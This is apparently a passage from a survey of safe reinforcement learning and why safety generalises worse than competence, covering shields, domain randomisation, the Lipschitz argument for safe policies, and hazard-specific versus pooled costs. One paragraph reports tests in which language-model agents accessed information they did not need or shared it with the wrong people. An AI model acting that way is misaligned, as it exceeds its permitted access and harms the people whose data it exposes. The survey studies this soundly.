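The forecasting shield gave better control overall, but the fixed rules prevented more lows, which are the more acute danger. Which shield is safer depends on how much weight a doctor gives to each hazard. Forecasting also raised the running time of the evaluation from about 10 seconds to between 330 and 434 seconds for most algorithms. The slowdown matters less with five minutes between decisions than it would in a moving car.

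### Inferring the dynamics during an episode

A robot has less time than a patient to reveal how it responds. In an earlier study with two of the same researchers, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, built a shield that adapts within an episode. Gravity, friction, mass, inertia and damping vary from one episode to the next, and the agent observes none of them. A forecaster predicts the next state as a weighted sum,

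$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t, a_t).$$

The functions $g_i$ are neural networks that stay fixed after pretraining. The weights $b_i$ come from a least-squares fit to data from the episode so far. In the braking example, the first touch of the brakes would show how little the car slows on ice, and the fit would shift the weights to match. The policy receives the weights as an extra input, so it can adapt too.

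When no obstacle is near, the shield lets the policy act freely. Otherwise it samples several actions from the policy, predicts the clearance $\hat m(a)$ that each would leave beyond the minimum safe distance, and computes

$$\text{score}(a) = \hat m(a) - 2\Gamma.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is an allowance for forecast error, and it counts twice because the predicted positions of the robot and the obstacle may both be wrong. Adaptive conformal prediction calculates $\Gamma$ from recent errors, with a target of only 2% of errors exceeding it. The shield picks at random among the highest-scoring actions with a positive score. If no score is positive, it takes the highest-scoring action.

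If the error bound fails with probability at most $\delta$, the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most $\delta + \bar\epsilon(1 - \delta)$. The term $\bar\epsilon$, between 0 and 1, accounts for the times when the shield finds no safe action. With $\delta$ at 2%, the limit is 2% if a safe action is always available, but about 12% if $\bar\epsilon$ is 0.1. For example, a car on ice 15 metres from an obstacle has no safe action left, so a better forecast at that point cannot help.

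The experiments used two simulated robots on four tasks, such as reaching a goal or pushing an object among obstacles. In training, the hidden parameters ranged from 0.3 to 1.7. In testing, they fell outside that range, between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5, and there were more obstacles. The full method also discouraged the policy from costly actions during training. It combined low cost with high reward on all four tasks, even though only the competing algorithms received the true parameters. CPO also kept costs low but earned less reward. Because the physics and the number of obstacles changed together, the test does not show how much each added to the difficulty.

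Pretraining this shield's forecaster required 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, recorded by a trained policy. The shield also spends the first 100 steps of every new episode collecting errors for calibration, and it runs without the calibrated allowance until it finishes. The agent therefore has the least protection at the start of an episode, when it has seen little of the new dynamics.

### Looking further ahead

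The adaptive shield usually forecasts only one or two steps ahead, because errors compound over longer forecasts. A car travelling at 10 m/s and making ten decisions a second covers two metres in two steps, which is far too little warning on ice. Legged robots have a similar problem, since a bad step may not cause a fall until several steps later.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained networks to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would still be upright a set number of steps later. Their shield alters an action just enough to stop the predicted safety from falling too fast. They stored failures separately so the networks would keep learning from them after falls became rare. The method reduced catastrophic failures on changed terrain and under pushes and noisy actions. Predicting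 further ahead caught more delayed failures, but made the networks harder to train and could make the robot too cautious under changed conditions.

Some shields use a backup controller to return the system to safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) reports that performance depends heavily on the quality of this controller and on the size of the region in which it is provably safe. In one test on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the shield maintained perfect safety by intervening at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot.

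### Caution from varied experience

An agent can also learn before deployment how much environments differ, and then act cautiously until it knows the new one. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) developed an early method of this kind, called CARL, in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*. The agent first practises in varied simulated environments where catastrophes do no real harm. An ensemble of networks, five in most of the tasks, learns to predict the next state and the probability of a catastrophe. The networks receive no input identifying the current environment, so their predictions have to cover the range of ways it might respond.

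In the target environment, CARL plans by simulating many action sequences with these networks. It gives each sequence $A$ the score

$$R_\lambda(A) = R(A) - \lambda\, g(A),$$

where $R(A)$ is the predicted reward and $g(A)$ adds up, over the steps of the plan, the share of networks that put the probability of catastrophe above 0.5. The weight $\lambda$ is so large that avoiding catastrophe takes priority over reward. The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence, plans again, and keeps training the networks on what it observes. This is adaptation in the target environment, so the results are not zero-shot.

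In one experiment, a simulated car had to turn a corner without touching the edge of the road. Car widths ranged from 0.05 to 0.1 in training and reached 0.2 in testing. Here too the hazard stays in place, but a wider car touches the edge from positions that were safe for a narrower one. At the greatest width, only CARL completed the turn, by driving slowly and swinging wide. The same method without the catastrophe penalty hit the edge in nearly every attempt, which suggests that CARL succeeded because the penalty made it cautious.

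Caution did not always prevent failure. In a task that involved balancing a pole on a cart, the training poles had lengths from 0.4 to 0.8. At lengths of 1.5 and above, nearly every method failed in every episode, and CARL only delayed the failure. More caution could also cause collisions. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the threshold for predicting a catastrophe from 0.5 to 0.25, the car often failed to turn and sometimes hit parts of the road edge that it had not encountered in training. CARL also needs every training state to be labeled as catastrophic or not. A variant without labels, which judged each plan by the worst half of its predicted rewards, did much worse on a running robot with a disabled joint.

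Training across varied simulations, known as domain randomisation, is now standard in robotics, but the usual cost constraint can hide rare dangers. Suppose 5 of 100 simulated roads are icy and the limit is a 5% crash rate. An agent that always brakes at 10 metres crashes on the five icy roads and meets the limit exactly. If the real road is icy, it crashes every time. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, prove that the real cost can exceed the simulated average by an amount that depends on the mismatch between simulated and real dynamics. They cannot measure this mismatch in advance, so they estimate it from how much the simulators disagree with each other. During training, the cost becomes

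$$\tilde c(s, a) = c(s, a) + \lambda\, v(s, a),$$

where $v(s, a)$ is the variance of the next states that different simulators predict. Hard braking would be expensive under this rule, because its effect depends on friction. Gentle braking works equally well on dry and icy roads, so the rule would favour an agent that starts to brake early.

To test the method, As and colleagues trained policies only in simulation and then ran them on a real remote-controlled race car and a real four-legged robot. Policies from ordinary domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but far exceeded it in reality, while SPiDR's policies met it in both. There were only five trials for the car and ten for the robot. The safety proof also assumes that the penalty is at least as large as the true mismatch. The penalty is based on how much the simulators' predictions differ, so it does not account for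 an effect they all leave out. In another race-car test, run in simulation, the training simulator left out some of the relevant physics, and SPiDR was still the only method that stayed within the limit.

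## Why safe behaviour can transfer less well than competence

Better training might remove the causes of the failures described so far, such as too few maps or dynamics the agent had never encountered. Slutzky, Alexander and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that part of the problem would remain. They study agents that receive a new task in a familiar environment, and claim that the relationship between a task and the safe way to do it is more complicated than the relationship between a task and the direct way to do it. If they are right, an agent that performs its training tasks both well and safely may perform a new task well but unsafely.

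### A goal behind an obstacle

Suppose a robot's goal is ten metres away, and a pillar with a one-metre radius stands halfway. The goal lies 10 centimetres left of the line from the robot through the pillar's centre, so the shortest safe route passes the pillar on the left. If someone moves the goal 20 centimetres to the right, the shortest safe route passes the pillar on the right, at least two metres from where it passed before. A robot that ignored the pillar would drive straight to the goal both times, and the midpoint of its path would move by only 10 centimetres.

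A neural network may be given a goal that lies between those it was trained on. If it blends the routes it knows, averaging two direct routes gives another good direct route, but averaging two safe routes that pass a pillar on opposite sides gives a path through the pillar.

If goals can lie anywhere around the pillar, the route must jump somewhere. Michael Farber proved in *Topological complexity of motion planning* that routes can vary continuously with start and goal only if the free space is contractible, meaning it can shrink continuously to a point within itself. An empty floor is contractible, but a floor with a pillar is not, because a loop around the pillar cannot shrink past it. *A Motion Planning Algorithm in a lollipop graph* (2019) illustrates this with a robot on a track. On a straight track, "go straight to the goal" is a continuous rule. On a circular track, no continuous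 rule exists because the robot has to switch between clockwise and anticlockwise at some point.

Agents that learn by trial and error can have the same difficulty. In *Hysteresis-Based RL* (2022), a policy trained with DQN (the algorithm used in the lava grid) steered past an obstacle on one side or the other depending on where it started. When it started in the middle, small measurement errors were enough to make it crash.

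### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a rule $f$ is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in input that caused it:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) = \sup_{x \ne y} \frac{\|f(x) - f(y)\|}{\|x - y\|}.$$

In the pillar example, the input is the position of the goal and the output is where the route crosses the halfway mark. Moving the goal 20 centimetres shifts the safe route by two metres, a ratio of 10, and the direct route by 10 centimetres, a ratio of 0.5. If the goal moves only 10 centimetres across the line, the safe route still jumps two metres, so its ratio doubles to 20, while the direct route's stays at 0.5. The safe route's ratio grows without limit as the move across the line gets smaller, so the safe rule has no finite Lipschitz constant.

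The constant limits how much a network can infer about a new task from a training task. If a rule has constant $L$ and the new task is a distance $\delta$ from a training task, the correct outputs for the two may differ by as much as $L\delta$. If $L$ doubles, the training tasks must be twice as close together to guarantee the same accuracy, which takes about $2^d$ times as many tasks when each is described by $d$ numbers. This is a worst case, and a network may need far fewer tasks if the rule has a simple form.

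### Control with and without robustness

Slutzky and colleagues prove their theorem for a linear system, whose state changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the system's deviation from where it should be, $u_t$ is the agent's correction and $w_t$ is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The matrix $A$ gives the part of a deviation that carries over to the next step without any correction, $B$ gives the effect of the corrections and $D$ that of the disturbances. The reward at each step is

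$$r_t = -x_t^\top Q x_t - u_t^\top R u_t.$$

The matrix $R$ sets the penalty on effort. The matrix $Q$ determines which deviations are penalised most, such as loss of height or sideways drift. Only $Q$ changes from task to task.

The agent learns by imitating a teacher that applies the correction $u_t = K(Q)\,x_t$. An ordinary teacher uses $K_{\text{unsafe}}(Q)$, which gives the highest expected reward when the disturbances are random and average zero. A robust teacher uses $K_{\text{safe}}(Q)$, which gives the highest reward under the worst sequence of disturbances of limited total size, a property control theorists call $H_\infty$-robustness. The theory assumes that the agent copies its teacher perfectly on every training task, so any errors arise only on new tasks.

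Under three conditions, the theorem states that

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}}) \ge \frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\left(2 + 4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|\right)}\ \mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}}).$$

The norm $\|A\|$ is the largest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector. The alignment factor $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 if deviations persist most in the direction where corrections are strongest and least penalised. The first condition is that deviations die out fast enough. The second is that $A$, $B$ and $D$ are symmetric and commute with each other and with $R$, which makes it possible to split the system into separate one-dimensional problems in the proof. The third excludes some degenerate cases.

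### The theorem in one dimension

In one dimension the matrices are plain numbers and $\alpha$ is 1. With $B = R = 1$, the coefficient in the theorem is $1/(6A)$. At $A = 0.05$ it is about 3.3, so the robust controller is at least 3.3 times as sensitive to the task as the ordinary one. When $A$ is above $1/6$, the coefficient is below 1 (at $A = 0.2$ it is 0.83), and the theorem no longer guarantees that the robust controller is more sensitive.

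The bound is far from tight. In this case the exact constants are $1/(1-A)$ for the robust controller and $A/(1-A^2)$ for the ordinary one, so their true ratio is $(1+A)/A$.

| $A$ | Ratio guaranteed by the theorem | Ordinary controller's constant | Robust controller's constant | True ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.3 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 21 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 1.25 | 6 |

The difference comes from how disturbances add up. At $A = 0.05$, 5% of each deviation carries over to the next step. Random pushes largely cancel out, so without any control this carry-over raises the expected sum of squared deviations by only 0.25%. The ordinary controller gains little by correcting it and makes small corrections on every task. A sustained push in one direction builds up, and the carry-over then raises the sum by as much as 11%. Correction is then worth some effort, and how much depends on how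 heavily $Q$ penalises deviations.

The same formulas show why a high ratio need not mean that the safe rule is hard to learn. As $A$ shrinks, the system needs almost no control, so the ordinary controller's Lipschitz constant falls towards zero while the robust controller's hardly changes. The ratio can therefore grow without limit. A Lipschitz constant also describes only the steepest part of a rule. At $A = 0.05$, the robust correction grows steeply only until $Q$ reaches 0.0475, where it exactly cancels the carry-over, and then stays constant up to the maximum $Q$ of 1.

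Systems with more dimensions are harder to analyse, so Slutzky and colleagues estimated both constants numerically. They generated random four-dimensional systems and compared the two controllers on up to 4,800 tasks per system. The robust controller's constant was consistently larger, even where the theorem's coefficient was below 1 or its conditions were not met. They found the same result in eight-dimensional systems.

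### Three experiments

Slutzky and colleagues then trained neural networks to imitate a safe or an unsafe teacher and compared their errors on training tasks and new tasks. They measured errors on the training tasks using states or attempts that the networks had not trained on. In the table, the error for linear control and the quadcopter is the squared difference between the network's and the teacher's actions, as a percentage of the squared size of the teacher's action. For customer records, it is the percentage of actions that did not match the teacher's.

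| Setting | Teacher | Training tasks (%) | New tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Robust | 0.02 | 40.2 |
| | Ordinary | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Quadcopter | Hazard-avoiding | under 0.01 | 1.4 |
| | Ordinary | under 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Customer records | With safety rules | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| | Without safety rules | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The linear systems had ten dimensions and did not satisfy the theorem's conditions. Each student trained on 800 tasks. In a second version, students learned the controller matrices directly from 64,000 tasks, and the gap remained. The robust teacher's student had an error of 0.01% on training tasks and 12.7% on new ones, while the ordinary teacher's student had errors of 0.13% and 0.14%. In twenty dimensions, the robust teacher's student also had a higher error on the training tasks themselves, at 1.9% against 0.5%.

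In the quadcopter experiment, a small simulated drone had two seconds to fly to a target in a space containing 25 forbidden cubes, each 0.8 metres wide. The hazard-avoiding teacher had learned to keep out of the cubes, while the ordinary teacher ignored them. The students trained on 30 targets and were then tested on 10 new ones. On the new targets, the actions of the hazard-avoiding teacher's student differed from its teacher's by roughly 12% of their size, compared with about 5% for the other student. Slutzky and colleagues kept only the runs in which both students had fitted their training data almost exactly, so a poor fit cannot explain the difference.

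In the customer-records experiment, the student was a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, that filled in forms through a web browser. The teacher was the much larger GPT-5.2, either with a list of safety rules (the safe teacher) or without one (the unsafe teacher). One rule required the agent to warn the user before saving personal data. Others required it to flag invalid entries, such as a phone number without exactly ten digits. The student never saw the rules and had to infer them from examples covering 24 types of task. On six new types, the error rose by 9.5 percentage points with the safe teacher and by about 1 point with the unsafe one.

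### What imitation error can hide

Slutzky and colleagues measured imitation error instead of reward because safety requirements change how much reward an agent can earn. Imitation error allows the same comparison with both teachers, but it does not count accidents. A student that passes a cube at a wider distance than its teacher may score badly, while one that copies its teacher closely may still clip a corner of the cube. The researchers also measured the error along the teacher's flights, where the student's own mistakes cannot carry it into unfamiliar states. In the customer-records test, only an exact match counted as correct, so a proper warning in different words scored the same as no warning.

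The cubes stayed in place throughout, so the experiment tested new goals among familiar hazards. Moving the cubes would probably have made the test harder. The student received the drone's state and the target but had to infer the cubes' positions from 3,000 recorded actions. Some of its error may therefore reflect missing information about cubes along the new routes, and a student given their positions might have done better.

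The cubes also left room for a safe route that varied smoothly with the target. Every target was at a height of four metres, and no cube reached higher than 3.4, so a drone could have avoided every cube by always climbing by the same clear route and then flying level to its target. But the teacher's training penalised distance from the target throughout the flight, which favoured quicker routes. The student's difficulty may have come partly from this preference.

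### From imitation to reinforcement learning

Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only imitation, which they chose because designers often find it hard to specify safe behaviour and use demonstrations instead. Their argument applies less directly to the agents in the earlier sections, which mostly learned by trial and error. The best safe policy is just as sensitive to the task however an agent learns, but an agent trained on reward and cost does not have to copy that policy. It can settle on any policy that keeps cost below the limit, including one that gives up some reward for a smoother rule. In the pillar example, a robot whose goals all lie on the far side could always pass on the left. Its route would be slightly longer than necessary for some goals but would never jump from one side to the other. However, ordinary training gives the robot no particular incentive to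 find such a rule.

The theorem is narrower still, because it covers disturbances but not forbidden regions. It therefore does not prove the pillar intuition, which rests on Farber's result and the quadcopter experiment. It also compares Lipschitz constants and relies on earlier research to link them to errors on new tasks. Slutzky and colleagues list both limits but reply that their experiments also found the gap with forbidden regions and in direct measurements of error.

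Slutzky and colleagues call the difficulty inherent to safety, but it also depends on how the agent receives the task. If the goal description included which side of the pillar to pass, the safe route for each side would vary smoothly with the goal's position. Jestel and colleagues' robot received this kind of information from a path planner, whose directions helped it through mazes. Slutzky and colleagues similarly suggest learning representations of tasks and safety requirements that make the relationship between them simpler. The difficulty remains, because something still has to choose the side, but a planner with a map can do that without having seen the goal before.

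### Independent evidence

Slutzky and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which safety failed to carry over to new conditions, including the lava grid and diabetes studies. The diabetes study is weak evidence that safety transfers worse than competence, because keeping glucose in range is both the agent's task and its safety requirement.

*CORMA* (2026) shows the gap between competence and safety more clearly. It trained agents from recorded data to respect several cost limits at once, then gave them new combinations of limits without further training. On one task, an agent based on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, still earned a reward of 86.7 on a scale of 0 to 100, but its cost was 1.65 times the limit. These agents had to meet new limits on familiar tasks, whereas Slutzky and colleagues changed the task. Singapore AISI (2026), the country's AI safety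 institute, and its Korean counterpart tested language-model agents and found that those that completed a task had often looked up information they did not need or passed it to the wrong people. The tests did not compare familiar tasks with new ones, so they show that an agent can be competent without being safe, but not that safety transfers less well than competence.

Other results suggest that safety can transfer fairly well with suitable training. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* describes a method for training language-model agents to check each plan for safety before they act or refuse. The method uses reinforcement learning on comparisons between pairs of attempts. In zero-shot tests on unfamiliar benchmarks, it reduced harmful behaviour by up to 50%, while performance on harmless tasks held steady or improved. This is evidence against Slutzky and colleagues' claim if it means that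 more training of this sort would achieve little. The claim could still be true in a weaker sense, because an agent can become safer on new tasks and still lose more safety than competence when it leaves familiar ones.

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) comes closer to the remedy that Slutzky and colleagues propose. Its agents learn to estimate how many steps they are from an unsafe state, and this estimate does not depend on the cost limit. The researchers trained a simulated robot to press buttons, then transferred its policy to a goal-reaching task and kept the safety estimate fixed. At several cost limits, the robot did significantly better than one that had transferred its policy without such an estimate. It continued to learn on the new task, so the benefit was faster learning within the limits rather than safety without further training.

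## One general notion of danger, or one for each hazard class

The button-pressing robot in the last experiment estimated how many steps it was from an unsafe state, whatever made that state unsafe. Other agents learn about each kind of hazard separately. The choice matters most when an agent meets a class of hazard absent from its training.

In a pooled design, all hazards, such as lava, collisions and acid, add to the same cost, and one classifier or critic (a network that estimates future cost) learns to predict it. Kenton and colleagues' blocker would work this way in a grid with several hazards, because its labels recorded only whether a catastrophe followed. A pooled model may apply what it learns from lava to anything with similar features, such as molten metal.

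When an agent treats hazard classes separately, each class has its own cost function and limit, and often its own critic or rule. A designer can then forbid one class, tolerate a little of another, and see which limit the agent is breaking.

Hybrid designs share some parts across hazard classes and keep others separate. One network can process the camera image for every class and then predict each class's cost separately. A single model can instead take a description of the hazard as an extra input, so that it handles both "avoid lava" and "avoid water". Several specialised models can also each make an estimate, with another network combining the results.

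### How varied hazards are

*Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) catalogued 178 risk factors from 72 papers published between 2017 and 2022 and sorted them into 13 types.

| Type | Number | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard state | 36 | A harmful state that does not end the task |
| Death state | 32 | A state that makes the agent fail its task |
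| Random transition | 22 | An action with an unintended result, such as a slip |
| Constraint | 20 | A rule set by the user, with a penalty for breaking it |
| Cost | 16 | A price attached to an action, which the agent may choose to pay |
| Domain-specific | 14 | Risks peculiar to managing software projects |
| Variance | 10 | Reward that varies for the same action |
| Random start | 6 | An unpredictable starting state |
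| Danger sense | 6 | A reading of how near a danger is |
| Pollution | 6 | Lasting damage to the surroundings |
| Adversary | 5 | Another agent with the opposite goal |
| Random objective | 3 | A goal that changes between episodes |
| State obfuscation | 2 | Uncertainty about the current state |

These types do not group hazards by cause or by avoidance rule. "Cost" and "constraint" describe how a designer records harm, and a danger sense is information about some other hazard. Lava and a cliff edge would both count as death states, but a robot needs different clues to recognise each.

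The study also describes each risk by attributes such as its source, target and timing, which are more useful for deciding what to pool. Of the 178 risks, 127 do harm immediately and 51 do it later. A classifier that predicts harm one step ahead suits most of them, but not, for example, pollution, which usually hinders the agent only later. An agent that learns to protect itself may also learn nothing about protecting bystanders. The main victim is the agent itself in 148 cases, its surroundings in 20, and a person or another agent in 10.

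The catalogue also shows how little research has compared different kinds of danger. Of the 72 papers, 58 ran experiments in only one field of application, and the fields had few risks in common. Hazard states, death states and constraints made up two-thirds of the risks in engineering, while five of the seven risks in economics were random transitions. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues found no "very rare" risks, in which a risky action leads to harm less than 1% of the time, but they could not assign a frequency to 35 of the 178 risks.

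### One limit or several

Suppose a designer will accept an expected cost of up to 5 per episode from lava and up to 5 from collisions. Write these expected costs as $J_1$ and $J_2$. A pooled design adds them up and sets one limit:

$$J_1 + J_2 \le 10.$$

A policy with a lava cost of 9 and no collisions passes, although its lava cost is almost twice what the designer would accept. The pooled limit lets the agent use its whole allowance on one hazard class, and the agent will do so if the shortest route to the goal crosses lava.

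Lowering the pooled limit to 5 would rule out this policy, but it would also reject one with costs of 4 and 4, which is acceptable for each hazard. Weighting the hazards does not remove the problem either. If lava counts double and the limit rises to 15, a policy with a lava cost of 9 and no other cost scores 18 and fails, but one with a lava cost of 7 and no other cost scores 14 and passes.

Separate limits express exactly what the designer wants, but they can be harder to learn. *CORMA* points out that different constraints can push a shared network's parameters in conflicting directions, so an update that reduces collisions may increase contact with lava.

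### A class missing from training

Several of the methods tested in *CORMA* give each constraint its own Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_i$, the kind of adjustable penalty that PPO-Lagrangian uses. The agent maximises

$$J_R - \sum_i \lambda_i\,(J_i - d_i),$$

where $J_R$ is the expected reward and $d_i$ is the limit for class $i$. In a common version, each multiplier changes after every round of training:

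$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda_i + \eta\,(J_i - d_i)\right).$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast it changes. When the agent is below the limit, the penalty falls, but never below zero.

Suppose one of the classes is live cables, with a limit of 5, and no training environment contains a cable. The cable cost is then zero in every episode. With a step size of 0.1 and a starting value of 1, the cable multiplier drops to 0.5 after one update and to zero after two. Keeping the multiplier high would not teach the policy to avoid cables, because no action in training changes the cable cost and its gradient is therefore zero. A separate critic for cables would learn to predict zero everywhere.

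A pooled multiplier has an advantage if cables turn up later, while the agent is still learning. Lava and collisions may have kept the multiplier high, in which case the first contact with a cable is penalized heavily. A separate cable multiplier would have to climb from zero, by 0.4 per update if the cable cost were 9. In a zero-shot test, however, the multipliers have no effect because the policy no longer changes, so the agent avoids cables only if something it learned in training happens to apply to them.

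A class can also be missing by chance. If a fraction $p$ of environments contain it, the probability that $n$ randomly generated training environments all lack it is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If a hazard class appears in 1% of environments, the chance that it is absent from every training environment is 37% with 100 training environments and 5% with 300. The chance of missing at least one class grows with the number of rare classes. With twenty classes, each appearing independently in 1% of environments, it is 63% even with 300 training environments.

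An agent that learns from contact has to touch a hazard to learn about it. If a hazard appears in 1% of environments and the agent touches it in one in ten of those, the probability of no contact in 300 environments is 74%. Designers can reduce this risk by adding rare hazards to the training environments, but only hazards they already know about.

### False alarms and misses

Pooling can help with an unseen class if it resembles a known one. The same mechanism also causes errors. Imagine a classifier that has learned about danger from lava and burning coals, which are all hot and glow orange, and about safety from plain floor, which is neither. With invented numbers, it might estimate the probability of danger as

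$$P(\text{danger}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(-3 + 4g + 3h)}},$$

where $g$ is 1 if an object glows orange or looks as if it does, $h$ is 1 if it is hot, and both are otherwise 0.

| Object | Looks orange | Hot | Estimated probability of danger | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | Yes | Yes | 0.98 | Yes |
| Molten metal, not in training | Yes | Yes | 0.98 | Yes |
| Bright orange rug, not in training | Yes | No | 0.73 | No |
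| Live cable, not in training | No | No | 0.05 | Yes |
| Plain floor | No | No | 0.05 | No |

The classifier recognises molten metal even though it was not in the training data. It also wrongly flags the rug as a hazard. Heat and colour always occurred together in training, so the classifier could not learn from the data that only heat matters. It misses the cable, which matches plain floor on both features. Any threshold low enough to flag the cable would also flag the floor.

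Better features might distinguish a cable from a floor, but the classifier would still need some basis for labeling the cable dangerous. It could label everything unfamiliar as dangerous, but then the agent would also avoid harmless new objects.

Adding a separate classifier for each hazard class increases the total number of false alarms. Suppose five classifiers check every move, each wrongly rejects 2% of safe moves, and their errors are independent. If any one of them can block a move, together they block 9.6% of safe moves. An agent with many conservative classifiers may hardly be able to move. A classifier for cables would also need examples of cables, or a rule from someone who knows about them.

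### HazardWorld: a sentence that names the hazard

A designer can state such a rule in words. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, built a benchmark called HazardWorld in which a sentence tells the agent what to avoid. In its grid version, the agent collects a ball, a box and a key on a thirteen-by-thirteen map with lava, water and grass, of which it sees a seven-by-seven patch. A fixed notion of danger would not work here because the sentence changes from episode to episode, so lava may be forbidden in one and harmless in the next.

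The sentences express three kinds of rule. A budgetary rule limits how often the agent may enter a type of terrain, for example no more than five times. A relational rule sets a minimum distance the agent must keep from a type of terrain. A sequential rule makes a type of terrain dangerous after some event, so water might become dangerous once the agent has walked on grass. Crowd workers wrote the sentences in their own words, 984 for the grid and 2,381 for a simulated robot.

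The agent, called POLCO, keeps understanding the rule apart from choosing a move:

1. A constraint interpreter combines the sentence with the agent's view and produces a mask, a grid the size of the view with a 1 in each cell it judges to contain the forbidden terrain and a 0 elsewhere. For sequential rules it has a memory, so it can begin marking water once the agent has stepped on grass.
2. Another part of the interpreter predicts from the sentence how many violations the rule allows.
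3. A second mask records the violations so far minus that allowance. If the rule allows two, the forbidden cells in view contain −1 after one violation and +1 after three.
4. A separate policy network receives the view, both masks and the allowance, and chooses the move.

Yang and colleagues first trained the interpreter on data from an agent that moved at random, with the correct masks and allowances as labels. They then trained the policy with the safe reinforcement learning algorithm PCPO, using the interpreter's predictions as costs. This design is a hybrid because one interpreter handles every hazard class, but its output applies only to the hazard that the sentence names.

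### What transferred in HazardWorld

Training on the grid used 10,000 random maps and 787 of the sentences. The evaluation used 5,000 new maps and the remaining 197 sentences, and it changed the task by making the key worth −3 instead of +3. The policy network trained further on the new rewards without any cost signal from the environment, while the interpreter stayed fixed. The evaluation therefore tests whether an agent can learn a new task safely and is not a zero-shot test of its policy.

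Across HazardWorld, Yang and colleagues report up to 11 times as much reward as existing approaches and up to 1.8 times fewer violations. In the grid, POLCO had higher reward and fewer violations above the limit for all three kinds of rule. A network that received the same sentences and views but had no masks broke the rules more often and in most cases failed to improve its reward on the new task. This suggests that the separate interpreter preserved an understanding of the rules that the single network lost or never acquired. However, the study gives no error bars, and a ratio such as 11 can result from a very low score for the other method.

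In another test, the agent had to obey several rules at once after training on one at a time. Yang and colleagues added the masks together, kept the original rewards and did no further training. POLCO again did better than the network without masks. This is zero-shot transfer to a new combination of known rules, which a pooled cost with a fixed meaning could not provide.

The robot version had five kinds of obstacle, some moving, and the evaluation added four new goal locations to each map. POLCO earned more reward with fewer violations in most cases. Here the interpreter identified the forbidden kind of obstacle and passed it to the policy as a code. The code had one position for each known kind, so it could not have represented a sixth kind, even if a sentence described it clearly.

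The evaluation used new wording, maps and rewards but the same set of possible constraints as training, so the agents had already met lava, water and grass as hazards. The HazardWorld results therefore show that an agent can recognise a known rule in new words and obey it while learning a new task, but they did not test whether a written constraint can help an agent avoid a new class of hazard.

### Using pre-trained language models

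HazardWorld's interpreter learned how people describe hazards in the grid from only a few hundred sentences. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced it with models already trained on very large collections of text. GPT-3.5 condenses the rule, and a smaller model, a version of BERT, turns the condensed rule and a written description of the agent's situation into two vectors. If the cosine similarity between the vectors exceeds a threshold, the system predicts a cost of 1. A description of stepping on lava should resemble a rule against lava more than a rule against water.

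The researchers adjusted the BERT model so that rules about the same hazard had similar vectors and rules about different hazards did not. This raised recall, the share of real violations that the system detected, from 86.6% to 98.0%. Precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, rose from 87.4% to 89.8%.

Agents trained on these predicted costs became about as safe as agents trained on the true costs, and in some tasks safer. Lou and colleagues suggest that false alarms made them safer by teaching them to avoid actions that were allowed but close to violations. In other settings, the same errors could keep an agent from taking the only route to its goal. Shortening the rules with GPT-3.5 also reduced violations, from 6.8 to 3.2 per episode on a winding path through lava.

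A pre-trained model could help with a new class of hazard, since it may already associate "acid" with "corrosive" before the agent encounters any acid. But the main experiments used 20 constraints per task and did not hold out a type of hazard. The system described each situation with predefined templates. Acid would need its own template, so someone would still have to anticipate it or add another way to describe what the agent sees.

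Some rules concern a whole sequence of events, such as a ban on driving after drinking wine. In *From Text to Trajectory*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained one model to compare a rule with everything the agent has done so far, with high similarity counting as a violation. A second component spreads part of the cost over earlier steps. Under a rule against touching lava after grass, it can assign a cost to stepping onto the grass before the agent touches any lava. The same model handles every rule, and agents trained with it had violation rates up to four times lower than those of agents trained on the true costs. Dong and colleagues also report zero-shot transfer to environments with changed constraints. A changed constraint can still concern a familiar hazard, so this result alone is not evidence about new hazard classes.

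### One expert for each constraint

*CORMA* separates the classes further. Its simulated robots have up to three limits: one on collisions or leaving the permitted area, one on moving too fast and one on moving too slowly. For each limit, an expert network estimates how much reward the agent can aim for without breaking it. A router network weights the experts, and the system combines their estimates into one reward target. Another network then chooses actions that fit the target and the allowance left under each limit.

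Each expert gives a normal distribution with a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$. With router weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1, the mean of the combined distribution is

$$\mu = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\,\mu_i / \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \alpha_i / \sigma_i^2}.$$

Suppose the collision expert estimates 60 with a variance of 25, and the speed expert estimates 90 with a variance of 100. With equal weights, the combined mean is 66, which is much closer to the more certain expert's estimate than the plain average of 75 is. The combined mean is still a compromise, so it does not guarantee that the agent meets the stricter limit.

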